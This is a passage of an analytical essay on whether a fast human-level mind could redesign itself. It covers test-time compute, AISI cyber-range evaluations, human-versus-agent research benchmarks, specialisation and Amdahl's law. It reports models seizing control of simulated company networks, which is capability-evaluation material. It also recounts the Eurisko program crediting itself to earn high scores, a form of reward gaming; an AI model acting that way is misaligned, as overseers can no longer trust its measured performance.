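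Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and thinking time more directly. He trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board with pieces. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. More training improves the network's judgement, and the size of the search corresponds to thinking time. On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

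At that rate, a network that had received a thousandth of the training would need 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, times as much search to make up for it. A million-fold increase in search would be worth about 126,000 times as much training. But Jones tested searches of no more than 512 positions, and each network's rating eventually levelled off as its search grew, so more search can make up for only a limited amount of missing training.

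Jones also looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have shown that a network had discovered a key insight, but he found none. A network with twice the computing power of its opponent won about two thirds of the time. That is the rate we would expect if each side drew a number of random strategies proportional to its computing power, and the side with the best strategy won. Jones suggested that this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. If inventing a better mind needs key insights, we can learn little from Hex about how long they take.

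### How language models use extra time

A language model can use extra time, or test-time compute, to write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. According to figures from the Chinese lab DeepSeek in *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 made it write about 2.5 times as many tokens and increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent.

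Longer reasoning can also make a model worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With 500 tokens of reasoning, the models solved 28 and 25 percent of the problems. Their accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and had fallen by 16,000. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models and found that, on each test, more computation stopped helping after a certain point. That point came later on harder tests, but no amount of reasoning enabled a model to solve a problem that was too complex for it.

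Another option is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts the problem many times from scratch. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open model fix bugs in real software. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The bugs came with tests that showed which fixes worked. Without tests, someone would have to pick the right fix out of 250 attempts. If the chance per attempt is zero, as Finney thinks it is for an average person and general relativity, extra attempts don't help.

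A model can also combine the two methods by proposing an answer, testing it, and using the result to decide what to try next. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much such feedback helps. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 30 million tokens per task on five sets of tasks. In half of the runs, they also told the models whether each answer was correct.

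| Task set | Increase in tokens allowed | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), with feedback | 64,000 to 5 million | 15.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without feedback | 64,000 to 5 million | 8.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

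The exam results somewhat overstate how well the models did. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of a model's answers was right, and they allowed up to 999 answers, so part of the gain came from having more guesses. The medical conversations are perhaps the most telling case. Using over 600 times as many tokens made practically no difference, and when the researchers scored only a model's last answer, they often found that it had replaced a better answer with a worse one.

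### What is one model generation worth?

We can use similar measurements to work out how much extra time an old model needs to match a new one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tasks are hacking puzzles, each with a hidden code to find. The best recent models have a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

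So 20 times as many tokens make the horizon seven times longer, which is about 2.8 doublings. At a fixed 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 because the models themselves got better. Therefore

$$2.8 \times 4.7 \text{ months} \approx 13 \text{ months}$$

Letting a model think with 20 times as many tokens helps as much as 13 months of progress. The models that McFadyen and colleagues tested came out three to six months after their predecessors, so 13 months is about three generations. One generation of progress therefore helps as much as using 2.7 times as many tokens, since 2.7 cubed is about 20.

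A model running a million times faster could write a million times as many tokens in the same calendar time. If this exchange rate held over the whole increase, the extra tokens would be worth about five years of progress at the recent pace. That is a lot in AI, but the gain would come only once unless the model used the time to improve itself. The estimate is also probably too high. AISI found that progress over the past year was about 60 percent faster when it gave models 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of large token budgets. At that faster pace, 20 times as many tokens are worth only about eight months of progress, and a million times as many are worth about three years.

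An agent's token use also grows faster than the length of the task. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. A working week is about 40 times as long as an hour, but takes the agent around a thousand times as many tokens.

A more capable model can sometimes do without the extra time. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how well models answer without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that took o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, around 1,500 tokens of reasoning. GPT-3, from 2020, reached the same success rate only on questions that took o3-mini a single token.

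### Tasks the older model never finished

In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

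*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours, so extra time made up for less ability between these two models, but it did not for Sol. The network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. These conditions matter less for comparing the models than for judging how dangerous they are.

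A model that fails with one token limit might succeed with a higher one. About 8 percent of AISI's hacking puzzles were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To show that extra time won't help, we need to see a model's progress level off. On The Last Ones, another of AISI's simulated networks, a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped making progress there before using up its 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes a chart in which the progress of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, levels off early, while that of the newest models climbs steeply after the first million tokens.

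Anthropic's Mythos Preview provides a closer comparison, because AISI tested two versions of it about a month apart. The first could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial system, with 100 million tokens. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the second completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI expected even the first version to do better with more tokens, so it may just have needed more time to think.

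An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance did not level off in any of them as they used more computation. It rose with the logarithm of the computation, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount. A slow learner would therefore need a larger increase in computation for each further gain of the same size. If ten times as many tokens took a model three steps further, and it still had 12 steps to go, it would need 10,000 times as many tokens to finish.

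If newer models were merely more efficient, they would solve the same tasks as older ones with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on six sets of tasks. On two of them, including FrontierMath, the newer models were not clearly more efficient. On all six, they solved tasks that older models had not solved at any token budget tried. In three sets, including the mathematics and the hacking puzzles, these gains were largest on the hardest tasks. Some of the older models might have solved these tasks with more tokens, but the results are more like what we would expect if the models differed in quality as well as speed.

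### People and agents on the same research

Few experiments have given people and AI systems the same research problems with different amounts of time. The best known is RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR published in November 2024. It contains seven problems in AI research, such as making a program run faster or finding out how a model's performance depends on its size. METR compared 61 human experts with AI agents built on the best models of the time.

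With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the people scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents did best by making many short attempts and keeping the best one, so they spent most of their extra time starting again. The people spent their first hours understanding the problem and could then build on what they had learned.

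This supports the premise that extra time gives a human-level mind better results, at least over a few days and for people who already know the field. It also shows that a mind can be faster than a person yet gain less from each additional hour. The agents are now two years out of date. GPT-6 Astra worked on Zero Energy for more than 40 hours and eventually succeeded, whereas the 2024 agents would probably have stopped making progress long before that. The same change appears on FrontierMath, where the oldest models level off early and most of the newer ones are still improving at 10 million tokens. Making good use of a long time seems to be a separate ability that models had to acquire through better training.

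### What a checker can and cannot do

AISI concludes that extra computation helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. It seems to help less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

Part of the reason is that checking each step keeps mistakes from accumulating. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and a mind gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If a single mistake ruins the project, the chance of success is about one in 23,000. But if the mind can test each step and repeat it when it fails, it needs only about 1,010 attempts to finish the project, and a fast mind can easily make up the lost time. This works only if someone has divided the work into steps, as the researchers did for the models that solved the Towers of Hanoi, and if each step is small enough for the mind to have a reasonable chance of getting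 it right.

In some of the work of redesigning a mind, you can test each change. An emulated person could try to make the emulation run on less hardware, checking that each new version of the program gives the same output as the old one. A designer of language models can measure how well a model trained with a new method predicts text. Improvements like these can accumulate over a long time without anyone being a genius.

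It is harder to check whether a change has made a mind better at open-ended research. The fast mind is helped by the fact that a solution is often much easier to verify than to find. A person who could never prove some theorem may still be able to follow the proof, or check it with a program. If a modified copy starts proving theorems that the original couldn't, the original has good evidence that the copy is cleverer, at least at mathematics. But there is no similar test for good judgement about which problems are worth years of work. Mistakes could also accumulate, unlike in chess, because a change that slightly damaged the mind's judgement would affect how it assessed the next change. Keeping an unmodified copy to assess changes would reduce this risk.

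People can have a good test for a theory and still not know what to try. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, so for more than fifty years physicists had a precise way to check any rival theory. Some proposed an undiscovered planet, and others adjusted Newton's formula. To get the right answer, Einstein had to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time instead of as a force, using mathematics that few physicists had learned. His theory passed the test within days of his finishing it, but nobody else had found it, and we don't know that an average person ever would have, even with the test. Speed would make up for a lot of missing ability if redesigning a mind takes a long series of small improvements that a person could find and test one at a time. But if it takes even one idea like Einstein's, a fast but ordinary mind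 might make all the small improvements within reach and then get stuck.

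## Could one mind master every field needed to redesign itself?

Einstein did not know the mathematics he needed for general relativity. In 1912 he asked a former classmate, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help, and Grossmann found that geometers had worked it out in the nineteenth century. A fast mind redesigning itself alone would have no expert to ask, or at least none who could answer at its speed. It would have to learn every field the work required, which premise 4 of the argument from speed assumes it can do.

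An emulated person who wanted to improve their own brain would need neuroscience, from the chemistry of synapses to psychology, to predict how a change would affect their thinking. They would need simulation methods to check that the changed brain still ran accurately, and computer architecture to run it efficiently. To get better hardware, they would also need to know how to design and make chips. Chip making is itself a group of fields. The machines that print the most advanced circuits have more than 100,000 parts and make their light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

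To redesign itself, a trained model would need enough learning theory to explain why one training method works better than another. It would need expertise in choosing training data, and in distributed computing, to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one training run while some of them break down. It would also need expertise in chip design, and evaluation methods to test whether the new model is better.

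An emulated person could avoid most of the neuroscience by building a trained model instead of changing their own brain. This is consistent with the argument from speed, because creating a cleverer successor would be enough.

### A dozen careers

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) allows roughly ten years for becoming really expert in any field. At that rate, if the redesign takes twelve fields, one mind would need 120 subjective years to learn them.

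| Speed-up factor | One mind learns twelve fields | Twelve copies learn one field each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 years | 10 years |
| 50 | 2.4 years | 10 weeks |
| 200 | 7 months | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 44 days | 4 days |
| 1,000,000 | about an hour | 5 minutes |

Ten years per field may be too long, because the fields overlap. Someone who can design chips already knows a lot of computer architecture. Hall estimates that a mind a thousand times faster than ours could read a book in a second and take a college course, including the homework, in ten minutes.

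People don't master every field they would need because they would be old before they finished. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber* notes that a dozen doctorates would use up a person's most productive decades, while an emulation doesn't age and would have time for them. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so the example doesn't require a mind to keep learning for far longer than anyone has lived.

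### Twelve fields in one memory

Even without ageing, people forget. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick published tests of 733 people who had studied Spanish at school or college, some of them fifty years earlier. They had forgotten a lot in the first three to six years, but much of what remained lasted for decades with hardly any practice. A mind that studied its fields one after another would finish the twelfth 110 years after the first. Going by Bahrick's results, it would still know the basics of its early fields but would have forgotten many of the details.

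A fast mind could revise what it had forgotten, but revision takes time, as it did for the Border collie Chaser. If each field needed a month of revision a year, twelve fields would leave no time for research. At two weeks each, they would take up nearly half the year. Running the mind faster wouldn't change these proportions, because it would forget faster too. Good notes and a search engine would help more, as they do for people.

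Storage space is less likely to be the problem. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people add about two bits a second to their long-term memory. If each of the brain's roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses could store one bit, filling them at that rate would take more than a million years. But a brain doesn't store facts in separate places, as a disk does, and new learning can interfere with old long before the space runs out.

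Vinge told Wired that living for 10,000 years with a mind of human capacity would be like playing a tape loop forever, because there is "not enough depth in humans" to take advantage of so much time. A mind sped up a million-fold would live through 10,000 years in less than four days. If Vinge is right, the mind could probably still finish its 120 years of study, but it might stagnate in the centuries of research that followed. Nobody has lived long enough to provide evidence either way.

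### What nobody wrote down

Reading everything in a field may not be enough to practise it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and none had managed it from published papers alone. One laboratory had trouble partly because a wire was too long, and nobody had thought its length worth mentioning.

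Chip factories have the same problem on a larger scale. Intel's engineers used to copy each successful factory as exactly as they could, because they couldn't always tell which differences would matter. An emulated chip engineer would bring this sort of knowledge from their old job, but only for their own part of the process. To learn the rest, they would have to watch other people work, and at a thousand-fold speed-up a one-hour demonstration would last six weeks for them.

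Unwritten knowledge is less of an obstacle in software, because a mind in a computer can run the code and see what happens. That makes its program easier to improve than the chips it runs on, and a mind that left the hardware alone would have several fewer fields to master.

Fields also change while a mind studies them. At a 50-fold speed-up, the 2.4 years of study would cover six or seven generations of AI models at the recent pace, so what the mind learned first about AI would be badly out of date. At a thousand-fold speed-up, the mind would be only six weeks behind and could catch up in minutes.

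### The burden of knowledge

Human inventors have increasingly specialised rather than mastered many fields. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) studied American patents from 1975 to 1999 and the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade, and the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, which Jones interprets as a 6 percent increase in specialisation per decade.

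Jones's explanation is that each generation inherits more knowledge but is born knowing none of it. Inventing the microprocessor already took several people. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to a history Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones expresses the cost of an education as

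$$E = (b\,D)^{\varepsilon}$$

where *D* is how much there is to know in an area, *b* is the breadth of it that someone learns, and ε determines how quickly the cost rises. If the amount to know doubles and people spend no more on learning it, each can cover only half as much of the area. A fast mind can spend far more. If we measure the cost in study time and set ε to 1, a thousand times as much study buys a thousand times the breadth. If ε is 2, it still buys about 32 times the breadth, which would be enough for twelve fields. The equation leaves out forgetting, however.

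One of Jones's findings suggests that inventors specialise because their time is limited, not because they couldn't learn more. In 31 of 36 areas of technology, people got their first patent at an average age of about 29, whether they worked on furniture or on nuclear technology. In areas with more to learn, inventors learned a narrower part of the subject and worked in larger teams instead of studying for longer. That choice is sensible for someone with a forty-year career, but we can infer little from it about what a mind would choose if it could do 120 years of study in a morning.

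In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They concluded that people would not understand human thought well enough to build superhuman minds for a very long time.

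AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises three ways around the software problem that Allen and Greaves considered: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Language models are closest to the third. Their designers borrowed the basic idea of a neural network from biology but did not wait for neuroscientists to explain thinking. The complexity brake therefore did not stop progress as Allen and Greaves expected, though it may still apply to an emulation trying to improve its own brain.

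In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that building a leading language model is extremely complex and becoming more so. He expects AI to become central to the work without setting off runaway improvement. If he is right, each new generation of models will have to master more fields to redesign itself.

### Better off as an accountant

In *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 Foresight Institute essay, Hall argued that a new AI shouldn't try to redesign itself alone. He estimated that about 30,000 people were working on the science of intelligence, and assumed that together they improved it as fast as computer chips were improving. Each person's share of that improvement was 0.002 percent a year. A single AI of human ability would contribute no more than that, so its own research would barely improve it. Hall concluded that it would gain much more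 by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year.

Hall argued that even an AI good at designing hardware should sell its designs and buy better software. By the time it had learned to make chips as good as Intel's, Intel would be making better ones. He concluded that an AI working alone would fall steadily further behind the market.

But Hall's lone AI runs at human speed. By his figures, a mind a thousand times faster could improve itself by about 2 percent a year, and one 30,000 times faster could match the entire field, provided it could do every specialist's job in turn. The advice to buy improvements also suits a slow mind better than a fast one. To an AI running a thousand times faster than a human, a year's wait for the next generation of chips would feel like a thousand years. It might prefer to learn chip design, though it would still need someone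 to make the chips.

Suppliers that also employed fast minds could deliver improvements sooner, but then a whole economy of fast minds would be doing the work. Hall considers a similar case in which 30,000 copies of an AI take over the jobs of the 30,000 researchers. He calculates that ten years later the copies would be doing the work of about 5 billion people, and he regards this as the most anyone could expect.

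### Being good at something and getting better at it

Walsh also argues that skill at a task is not the same as the ability to improve that skill, and he considers this one of the strongest objections. He was responding to Chalmers, who had written that if people created a human-level AI through machine learning, they would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh sees no reason to expect this. By 2016, when he was writing, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that had not helped anyone improve neural networks. He adds that people, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

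An early AI program called Eurisko shows what can go wrong when a program changes its own rules. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written a program, AM, that discovered mathematical ideas such as prime numbers by making small changes to ones it already had. AM eventually ran out of interesting ideas. Lenat then wrote Eurisko, which could also change the rules it used to make discoveries. One of its new rules added its own name to the list of contributors whenever another rule did well, so it got a high score without contributing anything. Hall says that AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of open-ended learning that early AI researchers wanted, but that both eventually stopped making progress.

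Walsh's objection applies more strongly to a speech recogniser than to an emulated AI researcher, whose job is to improve learning algorithms. Language models now fall between the two, since they write much of the code that researchers use to train new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. However, Lambert makes the same distinction as Walsh, saying it is a big leap from models improving at some tasks to improving at building themselves.

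Yampolskiy calls this probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. He replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. That is true, but it doesn't support the argument from speed, which starts with a fast mind of only human ability.

Yampolskiy objects that people already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. He adds that nobody knows how far above human ability an AI would have to be before it could understand itself.

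An emulated person could record every neuron in their own brain, change any of them, and undo any change that did harm. But in 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that complete access may not be enough to understand how a brain works. They used neuroscientists' methods to study a simulation of the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, while it ran three video games. They could record all of its 3,510 transistors and disable any of them. Some transistors turned out to be essential for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other two games, even though the chip has no part dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. The methods found patterns in the data but did not explain how the processor works.

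Engineers do understand the 6502, but people designed it from simple parts with clear functions, and evolution didn't design brains that way. Jonas and Kording's result shows that the neuroscience on the list can't come entirely from today's textbooks. It doesn't show that the task is impossible, because a fast mind would have centuries to invent better methods than theirs.

### One mind against a civilisation

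François Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming library Keras, doubts that any single mind could do the work. In a 2017 essay on why an intelligence explosion is impossible, he argued that most of a person's intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people, so a clever person raised in the jungle would not invent science. Billions of people have built up this knowledge over thousands of years. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, and thought such an AI would be no more able than any one person to build something greater than itself. He added that researchers must train for longer and specialise more as knowledge grows, as Jones had found.

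Yudkowsky replied in a 2017 essay for his research institute, MIRI. He did not see why a problem that takes a civilisation of human brains should also take a civilisation of better or faster ones. His main example was the board game Go. Human players had developed its strategy over thousands of years, and no individual could have worked it out alone and beaten the best professionals. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and surpassed every human player.

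Yudkowsky also mentioned a 1999 chess game between Kasparov and thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with advice from four strong players. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concluded that human brains don't combine very efficiently, because talking is a slow way to share thoughts. Knowledge also passes slowly between generations, since every new person has to learn from scratch, while copying software copies its knowledge too.

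AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a single system can overtake the accumulated knowledge of a whole civilisation. But it played nearly five million games in three days, and the rules determined who had won each one. A mind redesigning itself has no such rules to determine whether a change is an improvement. Kasparov is a weaker example because he relied on civilisation's knowledge too, having learned chess from other people's books and games.

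Chollet also wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers ran a thousand times faster, with computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might speed up by only a factor of 50, but found it hard to believe that it wouldn't speed up at all. Chollet's view was not quite that extreme. In an AI Podcast interview, he says that self-improvement is real but usually doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

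Chollet is probably right that a mind cut off from civilisation would achieve little. But a fast mind could have a copy of civilisation's written knowledge, so his argument is strongest for knowledge that is unwritten or doesn't exist yet.

### Twelve specialists with one past

A mind that can copy itself could learn the fields in parallel. Twelve copies of the same emulated person could each learn one field, in a twelfth of the time and with much less to remember. They would need twelve times the hardware, but would probably cost far less than running one mind twelve times faster.

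The copies would still have to explain their fields to each other, because nobody knows how to merge the memories of two brains. They would understand each other unusually well at first, since they would share all their memories from before they separated, but after ten years apart they might misunderstand each other much as other specialists do.

Trained models have an advantage here because one model can learn the skills of several specialised copies, at least when a model can demonstrate those skills in writing. In 2025 DeepSeek trained separate versions of a model to specialise in areas such as mathematics, programming and searching the web. It then trained a single model on examples the specialists produced. That model did almost as well as each specialist in its own area, and further training closed most of the gap.

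Copies are less useful for providing new ideas. Lambert argues that thousands of similar agents would keep proposing similar solutions, so each additional agent contributes less. Hall had a related worry that a single mind might, after a very long time, become too set in its ways to see past its own approach. A scientific community can rely on someone to disagree with everyone else, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed that continents move and most geologists thought they didn't. Hall therefore thought runaway self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber* likewise warns that researchers with nobody to challenge them easily pursue dead ends or reinvent what another field already knows.

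A community of copies would need some variety. Emulating twelve different people would provide more of it than copying one person twelve times.

### Improving what you don't understand

The list of fields may also be longer than necessary. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, a reply to Allen, Cannon (2011) pointed out that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. An emulation would be an example, since its makers could copy a brain without knowing how it thinks.

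People can also improve things they don't understand. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a high tone from a low one. He started with random designs for a small area of a reconfigurable chip, tested each on the real chip, and bred new designs from the best. After several thousand generations he had a circuit that worked almost perfectly with far fewer parts than an engineer would expect to use. He couldn't fully explain how it worked. Some of the parts had no connection to the rest, but the circuit got worse when he disabled them.

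Training a neural network is similar. Developers choose the network's structure, its data and a measure of success, and training finds the rest. In 2023 researchers analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, and found that it was using trigonometry, which nobody had told it to do. Likewise, language models learned to translate between languages and explain jokes before anyone had worked out how a machine should do either.

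A mind that built its successor by training would need to understand training, but not how thinking works in general. This removes much of the complexity brake, but it makes evaluation more important. Thompson's circuit worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip, because it had come to depend on peculiarities of the original spot. Someone who understands a design can often predict this kind of failure, but anyone else has to think of the right test to find it.

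### How much one model knows

Language models provide the best evidence on whether one mind can have expert knowledge of many fields. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a test of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Equally qualified people from other fields got 34 percent, although they spent more than half an hour on each question and could search the web. Guessing would have given 25 percent. By the end of 2025, several models had scored over 90 percent across all three sciences.

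Models have also become good at a wide range of professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval test, models do tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, and experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the expert in 83 percent of comparisons. The tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, which real work often doesn't.

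More direct evidence comes from the fields on the list. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that score best. It found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, simplified a circuit in a new AI chip, and sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1 percent. One system therefore made useful contributions to distributed computing, chip design and model training, though human engineers chose the problems and wrote the tests.

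So a single artificial mind can know far more fields than any person, and it learned them all together in training instead of studying them in sequence for 120 subjective years. This makes premise 4 much easier to accept for a trained model than for an emulated person, who would start with one career's knowledge and have to learn the rest.

Models' knowledge is uneven, though. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis published 6,000 questions on 42 subjects and subtracted marks for wrong answers, but not for answers of "I don't know". Only three of the models it tested scored above zero, and no company's models were best in every area. Later models have done much better. Still, a mind that couldn't tell which fields it knew badly would be in trouble without colleagues to correct it.

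Training a model further in one field can also damage its performance in others. Lambert says the hardest part of finishing a model is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at tasks outside the training. The damage resembles human forgetting, except that it can happen within days. Developers reduce it by mixing in examples from the other fields, much as students review old material.

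Lambert thinks models are weakest at the breadth that redesign would need most. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together and balance many measures at once. He expects intuition and the ability to manage complexity to remain the most valuable skills in AI research. This is an informed opinion, but similar opinions about models have quickly become outdated.

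### Knowing two things and putting them together

A mind could know all twelve fields and still not combine them. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler separates general learning from universal competence, and neither is quite the same as originality. Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. He designed the ARC-2 puzzles to test whether people and machines can combine familiar ideas in new ways. In early 2025 even OpenAI's o3 solved only 1 or 2 percent of them. By February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 had solved more than 80 percent, so in about a year models acquired most of whatever ability the puzzles test.

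Sometimes a discovery requires only broad knowledge. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers go cold and numb, have unusually thick blood. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small clinical trial later supported this idea for one form of the condition. He had no medical training, but he had read both sets of papers. A mind that knew every field might find many connections like this.

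A mind that had mastered every field would still have to think of two facts at the same moment to combine them. In 2024 Mikita Balesni and colleagues taught language models pairs of invented facts, such as who a person was married to and the city where that person's spouse was born, with each fact in a separate document. When the models had to name the spouse's birthplace immediately, they did no better than chance. They usually succeeded if they wrote out the steps first, so they had learned both facts but needed time to put them together.

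Speed would help a mind combine facts from different fields, within limits. A mind that knows a million facts could combine them in about 500 billion pairs. Considering each pair for one second would take 16,000 years, or six days at a million-fold speed-up. But if a discovery needs three facts, there are about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> combinations, and the fast mind would need over 5,000 years. It would have to guess which combinations were promising, as human researchers do.

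People seem to lose some of this judgement when they change fields. Across millions of scientific papers and patents, the impact of researchers' new work falls steeply with its distance from their earlier work. This may be partly because they lack contacts and reputation in the new field, which wouldn't matter to a mind working alone. It is probably also partly because they can't yet tell a good problem from a bad one.

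Einstein had the mathematics for general relativity by the end of 1912. That winter he wrote equations very close to the right ones in his notebook, but rejected them because he thought they contradicted what was already known about gravity. In 1913 he and Grossmann published the wrong equations instead. Einstein took more than two years to find the mistake. At a million-fold speed-up, the same work would take a little over a minute.

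## What would a fast mind still have to wait for?

Einstein's finished theory predicted how much the sun's gravity would bend light from the stars behind it. Astronomers could check this only during a total eclipse, when the sky around the sun is dark enough to photograph stars, and they didn't get good measurements until May 1919. An Einstein running a million times faster would have experienced that three-and-a-half-year wait as three and a half million years.

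Waiting for the eclipse was a bottleneck, a part of the work that faster thinking does not shorten. Premise 5 of the argument from speed is that redesigning a mind involves little such waiting, but even a little can matter a great deal.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computer's work can save only the time that part used to take. The same is true of research. If a fraction *w* of a project can't be hurried and a mind does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

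$$S = \frac{1}{w + \frac{1-w}{s}}$$

Suppose a project takes a person nine years of thinking and one year of waiting. A mind running 50 times faster would finish the thinking in about 66 days but would still have to wait the full year. It would complete the project in about 14 months, roughly 8.5 times as fast as the person. An infinitely fast mind would also have to wait the year, so it would be only 10 times as fast as the person.

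| Share of the project that can't be hurried | Thinking 50× faster | 1,000× faster | 1,000,000× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| A tenth | 8.5× | 9.9× | 10× |
| A hundredth | 34× | 91× | 100× |
| A thousandth | 48× | 500× | 999× |

The faster a mind runs, the less waiting it takes to cancel most of its speed advantage. A mind running a million times faster than a person would finish a thirty-year project only 500,000 times faster if the project included about 16 minutes of waiting.

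*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to chip design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time writing a design, a tool that writes it 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast tool by 1.25. The fifth is an illustrative figure, but the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol measured a similar effect. The model wrote 14 times faster but finished professional tasks only 5.6 times faster. By the same law, even infinitely fast writing would speed up those tasks by a factor of only about nine.

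The formula assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that in real work they do, so a mind can often plan the next experiment while the current one runs. The share of waiting isn't fixed either, because a mind with plenty of time to think could look for a way to do the project with less waiting. Amdahl's law therefore limits one way of doing a project.

### Adding a factory to the halving series

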